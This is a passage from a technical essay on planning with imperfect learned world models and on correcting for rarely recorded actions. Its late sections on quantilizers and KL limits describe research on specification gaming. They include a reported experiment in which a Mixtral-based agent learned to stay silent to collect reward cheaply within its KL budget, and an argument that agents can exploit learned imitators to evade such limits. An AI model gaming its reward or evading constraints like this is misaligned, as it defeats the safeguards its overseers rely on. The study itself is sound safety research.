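An analyst can try to estimate the prior from the spread of the options themselves, but this needs many options. If the 20 roads are equally fast, the variance of their ten-trip averages should be about 10. If their true average travel times differ with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the variance should be about 14. In either case, the observed variance typically varies by 3 to 5 from one log to another, so 20 roads are too few to distinguish the two cases.

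If every road has the same prior and the same amount of data, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations without changing the ranking of the side roads. If the amounts of data differ, the ranking can change. An apparent saving of 5 minutes shrinks to 1.4 on a road with 10 trips, while an apparent saving of 3 minutes shrinks to 2.4 on a road with 100. The estimates also depend on the prior mean. If the agent correctly expects side roads to be 3 minutes slower than the valley, a road with 10 trips has to appear more than 7.5 minutes faster before the agent will switch. When all 20 side roads really are 3 minutes slower, the agent switches in about 1% of logs instead of 98%.

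The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, shows that valuing the selected option accurately and minimizing regret can require different corrections.

The formula is harder to apply to a world model than to a table of averages because it needs a standard error for each prediction, which many world models don't provide. It also treats errors as random noise, so it can't remove bias caused by extrapolation. Pessimistic planners, which penalize unfamiliar actions, likewise need some measure of how unreliable each prediction is.

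### How search finds the model's errors

Some planners search for good actions with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted scores, samples new ones around them and repeats. Others use gradient-based planning, which calculates how a small change to each action would change the predicted score, then repeatedly adjusts the actions to improve it. Gradient-based planning is much faster than CEM, but nothing in it keeps the actions similar to those in the training data.

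Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared gradient-based planning with CEM in a simulated maze. Both used a latent world model, which predicts a compact numerical summary of the next image instead of the image itself. After each round of optimization, the researchers compared the plan's predicted distance from the goal with its actual distance in the simulator. As gradient-based planning continued, the predicted distance fell but the actual distance did not, so the gap between them grew. CEM had almost no gap, even though it evaluated many more action sequences. Whether extra search makes a plan's score less trustworthy therefore depends partly on the search method.

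The researchers tried two ways of retraining the model. In the first, they ran the gradient-based planner's plans in the simulator and added the results to the training data. In the second, adversarial training, they slightly changed recorded situations and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model on the altered examples. The table gives the share of goals the planner reached.

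| Task | Gradient-based, original model | Gradient-based, trained on its own plans | Gradient-based, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own plans didn't close the gap between predicted and actual distance, which suggests that missing data isn't the whole explanation. Adversarial training reduced the gap and also made the predicted score change more smoothly with the actions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a smooth score is crucial. Tiny bumps in a learned function may hardly affect its average accuracy, yet they can send a gradient-based planner in the wrong direction.

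Sampling-based planners can also choose overrated plans. Pandya gave models the same 256 candidate plans in each of 1,911 situations and used the simulator to find each plan's true cost, in units roughly equal to pixels. With the model trained only on demonstrations, the chosen plan cost 5.9 more than predicted and 7.6 more than the best candidate. Adding simulated results of altered actions to the training data reduced these gaps to 2.3 and 2.8. In live runs, the better model still predicted that its chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress on average, but they made only 1.2 in the simulator.

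These errors determined whether planning helped. Pandya measured the largest share of the target that the block covered in each run. With the demonstration-only model, following the learned policy without planning gave an average coverage of 72%, and planning reduced it to 44%. With the model that had also learned from altered actions, planning raised coverage from 71% to 78%. Keeping that model's proposals but replacing its scores with exact scores from the simulator added another 12 points. Replacing the predictions used to generate proposals made no detectable difference, so the errors that mattered here were in comparing the candidates.

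Better predictions don't make every search succeed, however. One version of the planner started each search from its previous plan instead of a fresh proposal from the policy, and it averaged only 49% coverage even with exact predictions from the simulator.

### Errors over a rollout

A planner evaluates a sequence of actions by performing a rollout, in which it feeds the model's prediction for one step back in as the starting point for the next. An early error therefore affects every later prediction. It can also take the rollout into situations that never appeared in training, where further errors are likely.

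How fast the error grows depends on what the environment does with a deviation. If each step adds a new error e and multiplies the existing error by L, then after n steps

total error = e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose the model underestimates the driving time on each of 20 stretches of road by one minute. If delays add up, L is 1 and the total error is 20 minutes. If lateness takes the van further into rush hour, so that each minute of existing delay adds six seconds on the next stretch, L is 1.1 and the total is 57 minutes. If drivers instead make up a tenth of any delay on each stretch, L is 0.9 and the total stays below 9 minutes. Replanning after every action reduces the problem, because each new rollout starts from the real situation, but the planner still uses a long prediction to choose its next action.

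In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. They prove that, with finitely many situations and actions, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable when the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, even if that range includes only nearly optimal ones. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases where all the policies have the same value. They also work out how far ahead a planner can safely look.

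The theorem doesn't say how serious the misranking is. It might involve two policies that are almost equally good. The researchers therefore also consider a tolerance ε, and ask when the model can never prefer one policy by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, they can guarantee this up to a horizon of

H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] steps.

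Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, over all situations and actions. The horizon is the effective horizon of a planner that gives later rewards less and less weight. If ε is 1, the largest possible reward for a single step, and δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so a hundredfold reduction in error makes the safe horizon only about nine times longer.

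Because δ is the largest error, not the average, a single badly predicted action can determine it. If the model is completely wrong about one rare action, δ is 1 and the guaranteed horizon is 2 steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a planner can do better if the rare action matters little to its task.

When a planner searches deeper, its prediction errors accumulate and it chooses among more action sequences. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid where an agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At a depth of four steps, the planner compares 4⁴, or 256, action sequences, each predicted with four steps of accumulated error. They added noise either to features that mattered for the task, such as the positions of the agent and key, or to irrelevant ones. Noise in the relevant features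 did more damage the deeper the planner searched, but noise in the irrelevant features did none at any depth.

Compounding error doesn't always explain failure on distant goals. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a latent world model whose planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The paper traces the drop to how the planner scored plans and finds that the model needed no improvement. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was best at reaching distant goals.

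*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) similarly finds that a model can guide planning only when the target is close to the end of the imagined trajectory. A planner that judges plans by how far they end from a distant goal may learn little from a short rollout, even an accurate one. For instance, a van may need to start by driving away from its destination to get around a mountain.

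### Low average error and bad plans

The usual test of a world model, its average prediction error, can miss the errors that matter to a planner. In the grid experiment, Wang, Fan and Huang built two models whose total errors differed by 1%. One had nearly all its error in irrelevant features, such as the position of a distracting object, and its planner succeeded 97% of the time. The other had much of its error in relevant features, and its planner succeeded 37% of the time.

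Across 55 models, total error had a weak rank correlation with success (−0.25), while error in the relevant features had a correlation of −0.84. Most of these models had artificial noise that the researchers had designed. Among the seven models that learned from data, neither measure correlated reliably with success, and the model with the lowest error in the relevant features succeeded only 4% of the time.

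A model can also have low prediction error because it represents different situations with nearly the same numbers, which are easy to predict but almost useless for comparing actions. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. Removing part of a latent model's training objective cut its prediction error by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success fell on every task.

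Their main experiment used models that had not collapsed. For each starting situation, they split the model's error into a part shared by all 300 candidate plans and a part specific to each plan. If a model adds 20 minutes to every road on a snowy day, the shared error is large, but the fastest road still looks fastest. If it instead overestimates one road by 10 minutes and underestimates another by 10, the planner could choose the slower one. The shared part was the larger one in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific part improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

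Error shared by all the predictions can still do harm. When a planner scores plans by squared distance from a goal, shifting every prediction by the same amount can change the plans' order. In a separate test with another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also ran 72 training runs, some with objectives meant to improve the plan-specific predictions. Some of the measured errors improved, but they could not confirm that the planners succeeded more often.

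*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on Push-T as conditions moved away from the training data. It used 256 trajectories from each of four conditions: training demonstrations, unseen demonstrations, random actions, and random actions with altered colors, shapes, sizes and backgrounds. Prediction error was higher in the less familiar conditions, but within each condition, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A model's average error was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular plan would work.

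In another test, the researchers changed one feature of the scene at a time. Changing only the background color reduced one model's success rate from 51% to 6%. This shows that planning can fail in unfamiliar scenes, but not that it overrates unfamiliar actions. The closest evidence on actions concerns TD-MPC2, a method that normally collects new data as it learns. When the researchers trained it on a fixed set of demonstrations, it succeeded in 12% of trials, compared with 75% to 94% for the other four methods. They conjecture that its planner generated actions outside the training data, for which the model's predictions were wrong.

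Poor predictions for rare events can also make good plans look bad. In the grid experiment, one model learned from 12,000 random moves that almost never included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent reached the key, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", where 1 means yes. The door needs at least 0.5, so every imagined route through it failed, and the planner never reached the goal.

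### When planning still helps

Whether to plan with an imperfect model depends partly on the alternative. In a door-opening task, Pandya trained one model on expert demonstrations and another on a mixture of expert and noisier runs. Planning succeeded in 79% of trials with the expert-only model and 88% with the mixed-data model, but a policy that imitated the expert succeeded in 99%. Imitation did better here because the test closely resembled the demonstrations.

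Planning can be much better when the situation changes. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) trained a video world model on robot demonstrations and randomly perturbed versions of them. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes a movement. The world model then generates a video of the likely result, and the vision-language model uses the video to correct the proposal and choose among nearby alternatives.

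The researchers moved the objects in six simulated tasks to new positions and ran 50 trials of each task. A leading policy trained by imitation succeeded in 1.7% of trials, often reaching for the places where objects had been during training. The planner succeeded in 82% of trials, but in only 38% without imagined outcomes, so the world model's predictions accounted for a large part of the improvement. On two real-robot tasks, with 20 trials each, the planner succeeded in 65% of trials with imagined outcomes and 10% without them.

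The planner achieved this with a small, structured search, evaluating only six imagined rollouts at a time in the simulated tests. Zhang, Huang and Du derive an upper bound on the value lost in one planning step that helps explain why such a small search can be enough. One term in the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of dimensions the planner searches. In three dimensions, halving that term takes eight times as many candidates. Separate terms cover errors in the world model and in the ranking of its predictions, and adding candidates reduces neither.

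## Detecting and correcting for actions with too little data

Considering more candidates can't correct a wrong prediction, so a planner needs to detect which of its predictions lack data. Kim and colleagues, who measured how a planner's regret rises as support falls, built a method called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore) that does this and then picks a remedy.

### From model error to regret

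CURE starts from an upper bound on regret:

regret ≤ ε × ‖w* − w‖ + predicted loss.

In this formula, w is the planner's importance weights, and w* is the weights of an ideal planner that always takes the best action. The double bars mean a root mean square over the recorded data. The model error, ε, is the root-mean-square error in the predicted values after subtracting any error shared by all the actions in a scene. The predicted loss is how much higher the model rates the best action than the planner's own choices.

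The proof is short:

- Regret is the average true value under the ideal planner minus the average true value under the planner in use.
- Each true value equals the model's prediction plus an error. The predictions alone give the predicted loss.
- What remains is each action's error times the difference between the two planners' probabilities of taking it. Shared errors cancel, because both sets of probabilities add up to one.
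- Importance weights turn this sum into an average over the recorded data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average to ε × ‖w* − w‖.

If the ideal planner always takes action a* and the planner in use always takes a different action a, then

‖w* − w‖ = √(1/b(a*) + 1/b(a)).

With a log split evenly between the valley and the mountain, this factor is 2. In the delivery log, where only one trip in a thousand crossed the mountain, it is about 32. The same model error can therefore add 16 times as much to the bound.

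Nobody knows the ideal planner in advance, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner with each fixed action instead. The certificate for action a is

certificate = average predicted advantage over always taking a − ε × ‖wₐ − w‖,

where wₐ holds the weights of a planner that always takes a. CURE certifies a model if every action's certificate is above −τ, where τ is a small tolerance. In that case, no fixed action should beat the planner by more than τ, even after allowing for model error and thin data.

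Suppose the delivery agent always takes the valley road, which its model predicts will be 15 minutes faster than the mountain road, and ε is 1 minute. The certificate for the mountain road is 15 − 32 = −17 minutes, so the model fails. It would pass with zero tolerance if about 45 of the 10,000 trips, instead of ten, had crossed the mountain.

The test is very cautious here. With two roads, an ε of 1 minute means the model misjudges the difference between them by 2 minutes, which is too little to reverse a 15-minute gap. The bound uses only an average error, so it has to allow for errors concentrated in the rare action. The test can also be too lenient, because ε is estimated from held-out data. If those data contain almost no mountain trips, the estimate may miss a large error on the mountain road.

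### The four steps

CURE trains three versions of the world model on the same data. One is a standard model, and the other two use reweighted training, which gives rare actions more influence. The method then proceeds as follows:

- **Certify.** It calculates the certificates for all three models. If none passes and there is budget for new data, it goes to Explore. Otherwise it goes to Upweight.
- **Explore.** It looks for actions with importance weights above a cap M that the model rates below the planner's choice. These are rejections that the data can't justify. It carries out some of those actions, adds the results to the data, retrains the models and certifies them again.
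- **Upweight.** Among the certified models, it keeps the one with the largest margin.
- **Rollout.** In each scene, it finds the actions whose predicted values are within 2ε of the best. If several remain and all have enough support, it imagines more outcomes for each and considers more candidates. If some lack support, it goes back to Explore.

A formula sets how much new data each action needs. With n recorded examples and K possible actions, the shortfall for an action is

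shortfall = n × [1/(K × M) − b(a)], or zero if that is negative.

With a cap of 100 and two roads, each road needs at least 0.5% of the log, or 50 trips. The mountain road has 10, so it is 40 short.

### What helped at each level of support

The standard model's regret given earlier is an average over four tasks: kicking a simulated ball in gusty wind, pushing a block with a simulated arm, pushing blocks on a table in simulation, and pushing blocks on a table in real video. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The table adds results for CURE and for single fixes, broken down by the share of recorded clips in which the action departed from the behavior policy's default.

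| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Reweighted training only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| More rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| New clips only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| CURE without new clips | 0.605 | 0.178 | 0.107 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

At 0.5%, CURE's figure includes 300 new clips that the standard model evidently didn't have. Those clips account for most of the improvement, since regret falls only to 0.605 without them. It is fairer to compare CURE with a model given the same clips and no other fix, which has a regret of 0.436.

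At 5%, CURE collected nothing, and the gain came from combining reweighting with extra rollouts, neither of which did much alone. Extra rollouts don't reduce bias, so they help more once reweighting has reduced it. CURE also keeps the standard model where reweighting would do harm, as it did on the arm-pushing task. At 25%, the standard model was already nearly right, and the small remaining gain came from extra rollouts.

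The planner's choice of which clips to collect affects how far regret falls. In the simulated table task at 0.5%, 300 clips chosen by CURE's rule cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Collecting clips of the action that the model ranked best in each scene gave 0.34. Collecting clips where the model was most uncertain gave 0.38, no better than recording more of the old behavior policy. Choosing actions uniformly gave 0.31, almost as good as CURE's rule, because nearly every action needed data.

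Scoring more candidates helped only where there was enough data. At 5%, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 128 cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 with a reweighted model and from 0.45 to 0.30 with the standard one. At 0.5%, the standard model's regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Its predictions for the needed actions were biased, so scoring more candidates mostly gave the planner more chances to choose an overrated one.

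The certificate was a good guide to individual decisions in the simulated table task. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. But only 4% of decisions passed at 0.5% support, so at that level the certificate is mainly a reason to collect data.

Video quality did not show which decisions to trust. When Kim and colleagues instead trusted the 22% of decisions whose videos most closely matched reality pixel by pixel, those decisions had a regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest. The standard model's videos scored better than CURE's on another common measure of realism, yet its regret was 3.1 times CURE's. That measure used clips of recorded actions, which are mostly common ones. A model can also produce a convincing video of an arm reaching its target when the real arm would miss. Only a small share of the pixels show whether a push succeeded.

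### Reweighted training

Ordinary training gives rare actions very little weight. Reweighted training corrects for this by multiplying each example's loss by an importance weight, usually based on a target policy that takes every action equally often. Each mountain trip then gets a weight of 500 and each valley trip a weight of about 0.5. Learning that the roads differ by 15 minutes now reduces the loss by 56 instead of 0.2, so training pushes the model strongly toward learning it. Reweighting also makes training noisier, because one mountain trip delayed by a flat tire counts as much as 999 valley trips.

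CURE's version is called ADIGen. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, designed it to avoid dividing by an estimate of a small probability. Instead, it trains a model to output weights w that minimize

average of w² over the data − 2 × average of w under the target policy.

For a single action, this is b(a) × w² − 2 × π(a) × w, which is smallest when w = π(a)/b(a), the usual importance weight. But a small error in the estimate of b(a) can no longer make the weight extreme. CURE also caps the weights.

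ADIGen then trains the world model with a doubly robust loss, which uses weighted real examples to correct the predictions of a preliminary model. One term in the resulting error multiplies the squared error in the weights by the squared error in the preliminary model, so halving either error cuts that term to a quarter. A further stage, retargeting, replaces the uniform target policy with the planner's own choices, so that the model becomes most accurate where the planner acts.

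On the simulated table task at 5% support, reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting cut it to 0.14. At 0.5%, all three models had a regret of 0.72 or 0.73. Reweighting still helped at 0.5% on other tasks, lowering regret by 0.23 on the kicking task and by 0.13 on real video. But it cannot correct for an action that never appears in the data, and ADIGen's guarantee requires overlap.

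New data is then the only direct remedy, and it can be dangerous to collect. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for self-driving cars, where the missing data is mostly crashes. It lets partly trained drivers make mistakes in a simulator. It also overrides a competent driver for a few steps, for instance by keeping the throttle open where that driver would brake, but only while the driver could still stop in time. The simulation continues until the consequences are clear, and an expert driving program labels every situation with what it would have done. A world model trained this way can learn what happens when a car brakes late without anyone doing so on a real road. The resulting planner completed 95% of its simulated routes, the most of any method in the comparison. The method still depends on the simulator simulating the consequences accurately.

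### Pessimistic scores

If no new data is available, a planner can deliberately mark down the actions it knows least about:

pessimistic score = predicted value − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the degree of caution. In a simple choice between actions, this can amount to picking the one with the best lower confidence bound, a value that the true one is unlikely to fall below. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a two-line proof of why this works. Write V for an action's true value and L for its lower bound, and suppose all the bounds hold. The chosen action satisfies V(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best), because the planner chose the highest lower bound. Therefore

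regret = V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ V(best) − L(best).

The right-hand side depends only on how uncertain the planner is about the best action, so overrated alternatives no longer matter, however many there are. If the best action has little data, the same argument holds with any other action in its place, so the planner does nearly as well as the best action that the data covers thoroughly.

In the earlier example, each of the 20 side roads has ten recorded trips and is really 3 minutes slower than the valley. An agent that trusts the raw averages chooses a side road in about 98% of logs. If it instead adds two standard errors to each road's average time, it chooses a side road only when that road's raw average is about 6 minutes faster than the valley's, which happens in 4% of logs.

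But suppose the mountain road is the only alternative and really is 5 minutes faster. With ten trips recorded, an agent using the raw averages would choose it in 94% of logs, while an agent using the pessimistic rule would choose it in only 36%. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value might be high.

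The uncertainty estimate can also be unreliable. For a neural network, a common substitute for a standard error is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. If all the models extrapolate the same way, for example by adding the valley's snow delay to the mountain's usual time, their predictions will agree closely and all be wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that generative models can make confident predictions far from their data, so they measure support directly from the data.

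Their experiments included four pessimistic rules. Three used a single world model, and one of these judged each action by its worst imagined rollout. At 5% support, these three had regrets of 0.276 to 0.297, no better than the standard planner's 0.257. A rule based on ten separately trained models did better, with 0.236, and came closest to CURE at every level of support. Ensembles can therefore be worth the extra computation, though CURE still had 10% to 25% less regret. A planner could also combine the two approaches by applying a pessimistic rule to a model that CURE had improved.

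A stronger objection to pessimism is that an agent can often learn about an action after deployment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The data covers only the first, which pays out half the time. Predictions from an ensemble of trained models disagreed about ten times as much on the second machine as on the first. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent plays the first machine for all 100 rounds, no matter how good the second one is.

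A Bayesian agent instead plans for the whole range of payout rates the second machine might have. It tries the machine briefly, then keeps playing whichever machine pays better. If the second machine pays 10% of the time, five tries yield two fewer payouts on average than the first machine would. If it pays 90% of the time, the pessimistic agent misses 40 payouts over the 100 rounds.

Ni and colleagues scaled this approach up to 33 standard datasets for simulated control tasks. Their method matched the leading pessimistic algorithms overall and set new records on seven datasets. It was most useful on realistic tasks where the recorded behavior was poor, since good actions are likely to be rare in such data. When the models disagree too much, the method stops the imagined rollout but doesn't penalize the action. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also replaces the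 usual penalties, arguing that they keep agents from fully using what a model has generalized.

For the delivery agent, learning about the mountain road is worth a few slow trips. The argument for trying the road is much weaker if the first trip could send the van off a cliff.

### Planners tied to the behavior policy

A planner can also avoid estimating uncertainty and simply stay close to the behavior policy. Kim and colleagues' main planner chooses actions with probability

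π(a) ∝ b(a) × exp(û(a)/β),

where û(a) is the predicted utility of the action and β sets how closely the planner follows past behavior. As β approaches zero, the planner takes the action with the highest prediction, among those with b(a) above zero. As β grows, it copies the behavior policy. This formula maximizes

average predicted utility − β × KL(π‖b),

where KL(π‖b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(a)/b(a)] over the actions that the planner takes. Developers use the same kind of penalty when they fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update. The behavior policy is the prior, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence.

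The delivery agent's prior odds against the mountain road are 999 to 1. The natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9, so the mountain road has to look 6.9 × β minutes faster before the agent takes it half the time. If β is 1 minute, a predicted saving of 5 minutes gives the mountain road a 13% chance, and a predicted saving of 15 minutes makes it almost certain. A large enough prediction error therefore overwhelms the prior.

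The protection also grows slowly as actions become rarer. For an action taken once in a million trips instead of once in a thousand, the required advantage only doubles, to 13.8 × β, but the noise in an average would be about 32 times as large with a thousandth of the data. An action with zero probability stays at zero, whatever the model predicts.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks actions by predicted utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of what the human might do.

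The aim is to limit harm that the utility function leaves out. Let D(a) be the base distribution's probability of an action, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) a hidden cost that is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q means scaling up the surviving probabilities by at most 1/q, so Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, starts from

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

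Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the human it draws on. If that human has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a disastrous shortcut, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, even if its model assigns the shortcut the highest utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, adds that quantilizers are the best strategies with this kind of guarantee. This is because any strategy with the same guarantee must keep each action's probability within D(a)/q, and it gets the most utility by giving actions their maximum probability in order of rank until the total reaches one.

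A limit on KL divergence is much looser than quantilization. A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. But a planner restricted only by a KL limit of 2.3 could take the one-in-a-million shortcut about 20% of the time, because the divergence is an average and the limit still allows a very large increase in the probability of a single action.

This protection also limits how often a quantilizer takes good rare actions. If the mountain road really is faster, a 0.1-quantilizer based on the delivery log still takes it on at most 1% of trips. Taking it half the time would require lowering q to 0.002, which raises the guaranteed limit on expected cost from 10 times the log's average to 500 times.

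The bound also covers only one choice from one distribution. If a disaster takes five unusual choices in a row and the agent quantilizes each separately, the factor of ten can apply five times, which multiplies to 100,000. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that their behavior depends heavily on the choice of base distribution.

Carey found that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the utility function can underrate an action. Without one, a quantilizer might pass over actions whose hidden benefits made the human's behavior acceptable. In three games with deliberately flawed scores, quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a driving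 task and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game. The quantilizers tested only approximated true ones, because they had to learn the top fraction from a limited set of demonstrations.

### When the base policy is a learned imitation

Both approaches assume that the base distribution accurately reflects what a trusted person would never do. In practice, the base distribution is often a model trained to imitate people, and CURE's planner also uses a fitted estimate of the behavior policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that relying on such an estimate can defeat the purpose of a KL limit.

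Suppose no driver would ever dump parcels in a ditch, but an imitator trained on their records gives this action a 1% chance because the records don't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the real drivers, because it sometimes dumps parcels and they never do.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. On the first day that both roads are closed, the drivers' records still have at least two explanations. The drivers may always be careful, or they may be careful only until both roads close and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both explanations fit the records equally well, since the two roads have never been closed at the same time before. If describing the exception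 takes 20 extra bits, the second explanation starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, and data from ordinary days can't reduce that fraction.

An agent can therefore wait for the new event and then act on the second explanation. This increases the KL divergence by about 14, the natural logarithm of a million, and does so only once, however long the agent continues. The theorem's upper limit on this increase depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how the real drivers would behave. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the paper proves that this process is extraordinarily slow.

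To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded positive, and the base policy was the unmodified Mixtral. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated this as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few replies. After several silent replies, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model rated the original teacher above the budget-20 agent in 89% of comparisons.

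A budget of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. The evidence comes from only six agents trained on one artificial task, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Although silence is a simple behavior, the experiment did not test the theorem's premise that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because the reward is. The experiment does show that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern with little divergence, most of it incurred once, at the start. A limit on the average divergence per word would miss this, because a longer conversation dilutes the initial divergence.

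One proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the human's behavior, rather than averaging over the explanations. If one such explanation rules out dumping parcels, that action gets a probability of zero. When the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within the same limit of the real person. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. These requests become rare over time.

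Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible explanations.

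## What a rare action reveals about why it was taken

A conditional prediction can mislead even when the log is large enough to make sampling error negligible. Suppose the delivery agent now has records of many millions of trips, and the travel times differ from those in the earlier example. The valley road takes 50 minutes in any weather. The mountain road takes 70 minutes in a storm and 40 otherwise, and storms occur on 1% of days. Drivers seldom use the mountain road, and 90% of their trips on it are in storms, because they worry that the valley will flood.

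The average recorded mountain trip takes

0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 minutes.

This conditional prediction is correct. If a manager hears only that a van took the mountain road today, 67 minutes is the best estimate of how long it took. But if the firm sent a van over the mountain every day, only 1% of the trips would be in storms, and the average would be

0.01 × 70 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.3 minutes.

The interventional prediction is 40.3 minutes, which is shorter than the valley's 50, while the conditional prediction is 67, which is longer, so the two lead to opposite choices. An agent that relies on the conditional prediction loses almost ten minutes per trip, and more records of the same kind would only make it more certain of the 67.

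The storm is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the choice of road and the travel time. A rare confounder can distort the conditional average more when the action is also rare. A storm and a mountain trip can't coincide more often than storms occur, so P(storm | mountain) is at most P(storm)/P(mountain). If vans took the mountain road on half of all days, at most 2% of those days could be stormy, and the conditional average could exceed the interventional one by at most 0.3 minutes. If they took it on a tenth of all days, the limit would be 2.7 minutes. If they took it on one day in a thousand, every mountain trip could be in a storm, and the gap could reach 29.7 minutes.

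Rarity makes this bias possible but doesn't guarantee it. If drivers chose the mountain road by rolling dice, the conditional average would be 40.3 minutes, no matter how rarely they took it.

### Adjusting for the common cause

If the log records the weather, the standard correction is to average the mountain trips separately for each kind of weather, then weight each average by how often that weather occurs:

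P(outcome | do(a)) = sum over situations s of P(s) × P(outcome | a, s).

The conditional prediction has the same form but uses P(s | a) in place of P(s). In the example, adjustment lowers the storm's weight from 90% to 1%.

The formula is valid only if s accounts for every common cause. Suppose drivers also prefer the mountain road when they carry heavy loads, which slow them on the climb. If the log doesn't record loads, adjusting for weather doesn't remove the bias from heavy loads.

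Adjusting for weather can also make the estimate much noisier. In a log of 10,000 trips with ten over the mountain, about nine of the ten would be in storms and one in clear weather. The adjusted estimate gives the one clear-weather trip 99% of the weight. If trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes in each kind of weather, the adjusted estimate has a standard error of 9.9 minutes. The plain average of the ten trips has a standard error of only 3.2 minutes, but it estimates the wrong quantity because most of those trips were in storms.

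If drivers use the mountain road only in storms, adjustment fails completely, because it must give 99% of the weight to a clear-weather average that doesn't exist. If we know only that a clear-weather crossing takes between 0 and 120 minutes, the interventional average could be anything from 0.7 to 119.5 minutes. Storms don't delay the valley road, so a model that filled the gap by assuming they delay both roads equally would predict 70 minutes for a clear-weather mountain crossing, the same as in a storm.

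Missing data matters less to the overall average when the situation it covers is rare. If the data included no mountain trips in storms, the average would have to lie between 39.6 and 40.8 minutes. But the agent would know nothing about crossing in a storm, which it might need to predict on a day when the valley floods.

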